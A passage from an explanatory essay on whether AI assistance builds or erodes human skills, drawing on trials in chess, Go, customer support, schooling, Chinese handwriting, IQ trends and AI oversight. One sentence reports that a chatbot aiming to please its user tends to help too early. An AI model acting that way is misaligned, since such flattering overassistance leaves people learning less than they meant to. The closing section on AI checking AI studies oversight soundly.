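The cases in which people were tested without the tool differ in how much of the task the tool took over and in who decided when it helped.

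| Tool | What the user still did | When help came | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus, India | Moved every bead | During lessons | Better arithmetic after three years |
| Go programs | Chose every move in matches | In training only | Better moves |
| Support assistant | Ran the chat, and used or changed suggestions | During every chat | Shorter chats in outages |
| Chess tips at set moments | Played most moves alone | When the platform decided | 64 per cent improvement |
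| Chess tips plus a help button | Played fewer moves alone | Also whenever the student asked | 30 per cent improvement |
| GPT Base, Turkey | Often only asked for the answer | Whenever the pupil asked | Exam scores 17 per cent lower than without AI |

Users do not have to do every step themselves to learn. In the chess trial, students learned less when they asked for help with problems that were hard but within their reach. Help with very easy problems, or ones far beyond them, made little difference. Calculators could fit the same pattern, since they interfered most with children still learning their multiplication tables.

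Teachers have to judge when to help and when to wait, which education researchers call the assistance dilemma. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research in which more effortful learning lowered early performance but improved what people remembered and could apply later. A chatbot that aims to please its user in the moment tends to help too early. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked the assistant about concepts and wrote the code themselves learned more, but they chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the result.

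The support agents are an awkward case because copying seems to have helped them. Agents who followed the most suggestions at first became quicker during outages, while those who often ignored suggestions did not. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that an agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use that in the next chat, whereas a pupil who copies a solution skips the exercise. He admits that the studies he compares did not test this. Repetition may also have helped, since the agents could see the same good phrase dozens of times in their job. The quicker learners may also have been more willing to take advice.

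Go players get unusually good feedback. A program tells them within seconds how each move changes their chance of winning, whereas they once had to figure out which of a hundred moves had lost them the game. The program does not explain why a move is good, so players still have to work that out. They can consult it as often as they like in training, much like the chess students with the button, but earning their living in matches where they can't use it probably protects them. The prospect of an exam did not protect the Turkish pupils, perhaps because their practice marks also counted.

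Expertise guarantees neither gain nor loss. In the chess trial, advanced players fell into the same habit as beginners, and more motivated students suffered smaller losses but still learned less with the button. Among the support agents, novices gained most, probably because the best agents already wrote much like the suggestions and had little to learn from them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

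To teach experts, a tool has to offer something they don't already know. Even the best Go players could learn from Go programs, because the programs were far ahead of them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached a rating of 3,900 on the scale that Go players use, while one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185.

The timing of help may matter as much as its quality. A Go program that comments on a move after the player has chosen it gives her feedback, but if it names the move first, she has nothing left to work out. The colonoscopy AI in Poland and Norway marked suspicious spots while the doctors were still looking, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors kept little of their improvement without it. A hospital could cheaply test whether timing matters by showing half its trainees the marks during an examination and the other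 half the same marks on a recording afterwards, then comparing what they find without AI.

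## What happens to a skill when a whole society hands it over?

Most people get worse at the skill or never learn it, but the society can still do the task at least as well because machines and a few specialists do it. This fails if the specialists disappear too. Young Chinese adults who grew up typing forget how to handwrite about one character in twenty in dictation tests, but nobody knows the rate for their grandparents' generation. IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century and then fell in some countries, and researchers have not traced either change to a tool. The main worry about AI is that companies will stop training beginners and run short of people who can check AI's work. Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer young people, but none yet suggests that experts are running out.

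### Skills that a few people keep

McLuhan used "obsolete" to describe cultures more than individuals. The average person's ability at a task can fall while the society's rises. If a good bakery opened in a town where 900 of 1,000 adults could bake a decent loaf, only 100 might be able to a generation later. The town would eat better bread, but its average resident would be a much worse baker.

The few people who keep a skill matter if the tool that replaced it stops working. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the 2000s, when satellites seemed to have made them unnecessary. It brought them back about ten years later, partly because it feared an enemy would disrupt the satellite signals. It could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. A navy needs only enough officers who know the stars and somebody to teach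 the next ones, even if, as Emerson complained, the man in the street does not know a star in the sky.

### Forgetting how to write Chinese characters

A fully literate Chinese reader knows 4,000 to 4,500 characters, and the sound of a word gives little help with writing it. On a phone or computer, most people type the sound in Latin letters (pinyin) and pick the character from a list. While an English typist still spells most words out, someone typing pinyin practises the sound of the word and recognises the character, but never has to produce its strokes. Chinese speakers describe the result with a phrase meaning "lift the pen, forget the character", and English writers call it character amnesia.

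The linguist David Moser (2024) recalls that none of the three doctoral students in Chinese he asked at Peking University could write "sneeze". Pinyin typing had spread as incomes and computer memories grew in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Stanford University's *80,000-plus characters, one keyboard*. By 2010, 83 per cent of 2,072 people in a newspaper poll said they had trouble writing characters (IPS, 2010). The next year the Ministry of Education told primary schools to teach an hour of calligraphy a week, but teachers complained to Moser that skill with brush and ink had little to do with the problem.

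In 2013 Chinese state television made a game show out of the worry that people were forgetting how to write characters by hand. When a contestant had to write "toad", 70 per cent of the adults in the audience got it wrong, according to Zuo in the *South China Morning Post*, but that figure seems to come from only ten people. Almog (2018), in *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese "Character Amnesia"*, argued that most of the evidence people cited was unreliable or invalid. Favourite examples such as "sneeze" are also words that people often say but seldom write. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Character Amnesia* (2010) asked how often literate English speakers write "sneeze" in a day.

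Dictation tests are better evidence. A person hears a phrase such as "the *qi* in 'playing chess'" and writes the character. She then sees the right answer and reports whether she wrote it correctly, knew which character it was but had forgotten how to write it, or didn't understand which one to write. In *Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that university students had forgotten how to write the character about 6 per cent of the time. In *A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 42 adults aged 19 to 22 each write 1,200 characters. The average character was forgotten 5 per cent of the time, and the most frequently forgotten one 59 per cent of the time.

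These rates fit surveys in which nearly everyone reports the problem, because someone who forgets one character in twenty will soon notice. But the tests left out the simplest characters, so people probably forget less often when they write an ordinary note.

No earlier generation took the same tests, so the results cannot show a decline. Typing may not explain all the forgetting, because children, who still do most of their schoolwork by hand, forget characters too. Xu, Langsford and colleagues (2026) report in *A 30-item Test for Assessing Chinese Character Amnesia in Child Handwriters* that 10- and 11-year-olds forgot 4 per cent of 800 characters, nearly as many as the adults. The hardest was the character for "boot", which about 42 per cent forgot. The comparison with adults is rough, because the children wrote only characters that their textbooks had already taught. Still, people probably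 forget some characters in a script this large, whatever they write with.

Typing may even help a little. In *Internet use predicts Chinese character spelling performance of junior high school students* (2023), Luo, Peng and Chen tested 447 pupils and found no direct link between internet use and how well they wrote characters. But pupils who rated themselves better at pinyin typing tended to write better. Typists have to choose the right character from several with the same sound, which gives them some practice. However, good pupils may simply be better at both typing and writing, and schoolchildren get far more handwriting practice than office workers.

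### Kanji in Japan

Japanese writers use Chinese characters too, called kanji, and type them by sound. Language Log's *Japanese survey on forgetting how to write kanji* reports that 66.5 per cent of people in a 2012 government survey thought they were losing the ability to write kanji by hand, up 25.2 points in ten years. By the 2021 survey about four in five thought so, judging by the figures in The Japan News' *Handwriting ability on the wane in Japan* (2022), although the question seems to have been different. These surveys record what people believe about their own writing, and pilots and pupils have turned out to be poor judges of their own skills.

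Research on kanji, unlike research on Chinese characters, also includes a comparison over time. In *The multidimensionality of Japanese kanji abilities*, Otsuka and Murai (2020) compared people who took a popular kanji exam in 2006 with those who took it in 2016, before and after smartphones spread. They concluded that young adults had become worse at writing kanji, and suggested digital devices and the growing time people spend on English as possible causes. The table shows average scores for people aged 23 to 39.

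| Part of the exam | Maximum | 2006 | 2016 | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 30 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Meaning | 60 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 0.2 |
| Writing | 110 | 78.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 |

If typing had caused the fall, writing should have declined most, because typists still read and recognise kanji all day. But reading fell at least as much. The number of young adults in the sample dropped from 6,882 to 2,290, so those who took the exam in 2016 may have differed from the earlier group. The exam papers were also different in the two years, so even the size of the fall is uncertain.

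*Is the use of kanji increasing in the Japanese writing system?* points out that word processors have also let Japanese writers use more kanji than before, since nobody has to remember how to draw them. In China, Moser sees no effect on literacy. He compares character amnesia to the treble clef, which most people recognise but few can draw from memory. Zhu (2026), reviewing Thomas Mullaney's history *The Chinese Computer*, reports Mullaney's view that the forgetting is a reconfiguration of how people think and write, not an inevitable result of technology. That seems fair for writing messages, but less so for filling in a paper form by hand.

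### Rising and falling IQ scores

IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century, which is not what we would expect if tools were weakening minds in general. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from 31 countries and found a gain of nearly three points a decade, which psychologists call the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. The gains were uneven. Flynn reported that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic.

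In some countries the rise has since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of about 730,000 Norwegian men tested for military service at about 18. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell by roughly seven points a generation. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, who have the same parents, so something in the men's surroundings must have changed. Immigration and less intelligent parents having more children, which some people had blamed, would not explain a decline within families.

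They could not say what. Schools, nutrition, health and the media all changed over those decades. The men born in 1975 took the test in about 1994, when few Norwegians had a mobile phone or had used the internet, so neither technology can have started the decline. Calculators and television were already common, but they had also been common while scores were still rising.

Surveys of adult skills are closer to everyday life, because they ask people to read a leaflet or work out a price. OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* compares people born in the same years at two dates, 2011–12 and 2022–23. In most countries, people over 35 lost a good deal of skill, while younger adults rarely did. The loss could come from lack of practice, but it could also come from ageing. Eric Hanushek, Ludger Woessmann and colleagues (2025) retested the same Germans after about three and a half years and found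 that skills did not decline with age among those who used reading and arithmetic more than average at work and at home. That fits the idea that people lose skills when they practise them less, although people whose skills are slipping may also choose to use them less.

None of these surveys can isolate the effect of a single tool. Nearly everyone in a country got smartphones within a few years, so there is no similar group without them for comparison. The second OECD survey also took place mostly before people had much experience with chatbots.

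Researchers can measure a technology's effects more easily when it reaches different places at different times. American cities got television in different years, so Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) compared the later school test scores of children who had it before they started school with the scores of those who did not. An extra year of television raised scores by only about 0.02 standard deviations. McLuhan wanted to test a population before and after television, and this study is probably the closest anyone has come to doing that for school skills.

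### Do language models make people sound alike?

Language models learn to predict likely words, so they tend towards common phrasing, and people who rely on them may start to write and talk alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* cites research in which college application essays written by AI resembled those of well-off applicants and varied less than human ones. It also cites evidence that writing styles are becoming more alike on Reddit and in scientific papers. But people can paste in a chatbot's sentences without changing how they write on their own.

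Unscripted speech is a better test, because speakers have to find the words on the spot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed more than 800,000 episodes of conversational podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using a blend of other words whose popularity had followed the same path before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44 per cent more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose, 13 of them clearly.

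"Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below the expected level. By then many listeners associated it with AI, so speakers may have been avoiding it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which of two words it used for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. This shows influence over a few minutes, and people pick up words from friends and television in the same way.

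People in these studies who said "delve" still knew the word "explore". Choosing "delve" is a habit, and speakers dropped it quickly when it became embarrassing. Unlike earlier fashions, such a habit can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, because they all use models from a few companies. These habits can include ways of arguing, which are harder to spot than a favourite word.

### Who will check the AI?

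The operators Bainbridge described had learned the job before a machine took it over. If AI does the work that beginners used to learn on, the next generation may never learn the job, and there may be nobody to notice when the AI is wrong. The most direct evidence for this worry is the trial in which programmers learned less with an AI assistant, especially about finding errors.

Doctors have the same fear. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* that uses "never-skilling" for when trainee doctors never acquire a skill, and "mis-skilling" for when a trainee accepts an AI's mistake and remembers it as fact. The doctors acknowledge that there is no direct evidence from medical training, and argue from theories of learning and studies in other fields, including the programmer trial.

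A shortage would also take years to show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profession has 1,000 experts, each of whom trained for 10 years and then works for 30. Firms stop hiring beginners for five years and then start again. The number of experts stays the same for the first ten years, falls to about 833 over the next five, and remains there for 25 years. To prevent the shortage, firms would have had to keep hiring beginners a decade before it appeared.

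Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall. The drop was mostly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Part of the drop may instead reflect technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations up to 2024.

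A smaller intake of beginners also does not prove that those who remain learn less. The Next Web reports that Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix mistakes made by its AI systems. This suggests that the company still needed their skill and could still find it.

Some people reply that workers will develop new skills in supervising the tools, as has happened before. Most programmers cannot read the machine code that their software produces, and few need to, because specialists maintain the tools that write it and anyone can test whether a program works. Supervision works well when results are easy to test. It is much harder when a mistake looks like a good answer, as it can in a legal opinion or a diagnosis, and the supervisor has never done that work herself.

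The other reply is that AI will check AI. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code, and reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human experts in 63 per cent of cases with naturally occurring errors. Current models are much better at this. But a check helps most when the checker and the first AI make different mistakes. If an AI gets 5 per cent of answers wrong and the checker misses a random 5 per cent of those errors, only 0.25 per cent of answers are wrong and uncaught. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the first AI, all 5 per cent get through. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models improved, which makes it less likely that a checker will catch what the first AI gets wrong.

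Researchers have paid little attention to whether people will keep the skills to supervise AI. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking and mental health and none on the loss of skills. Their keyword search will have missed some relevant work, such as research on how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, but that research mostly takes the human checker's skill as given.

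The *Nature Medicine* article proposes that trainees first become competent without AI, then learn how far to trust it, and only then use it under supervision. A hospital could do this, but training a beginner this way costs money because she works more slowly unaided than an AI does, and she may then leave for a rival that didn't train her. Each company is therefore better off if another does the training. The American government partly addresses this problem in medicine by paying hospitals to train new doctors, but few other professions have anything similar.
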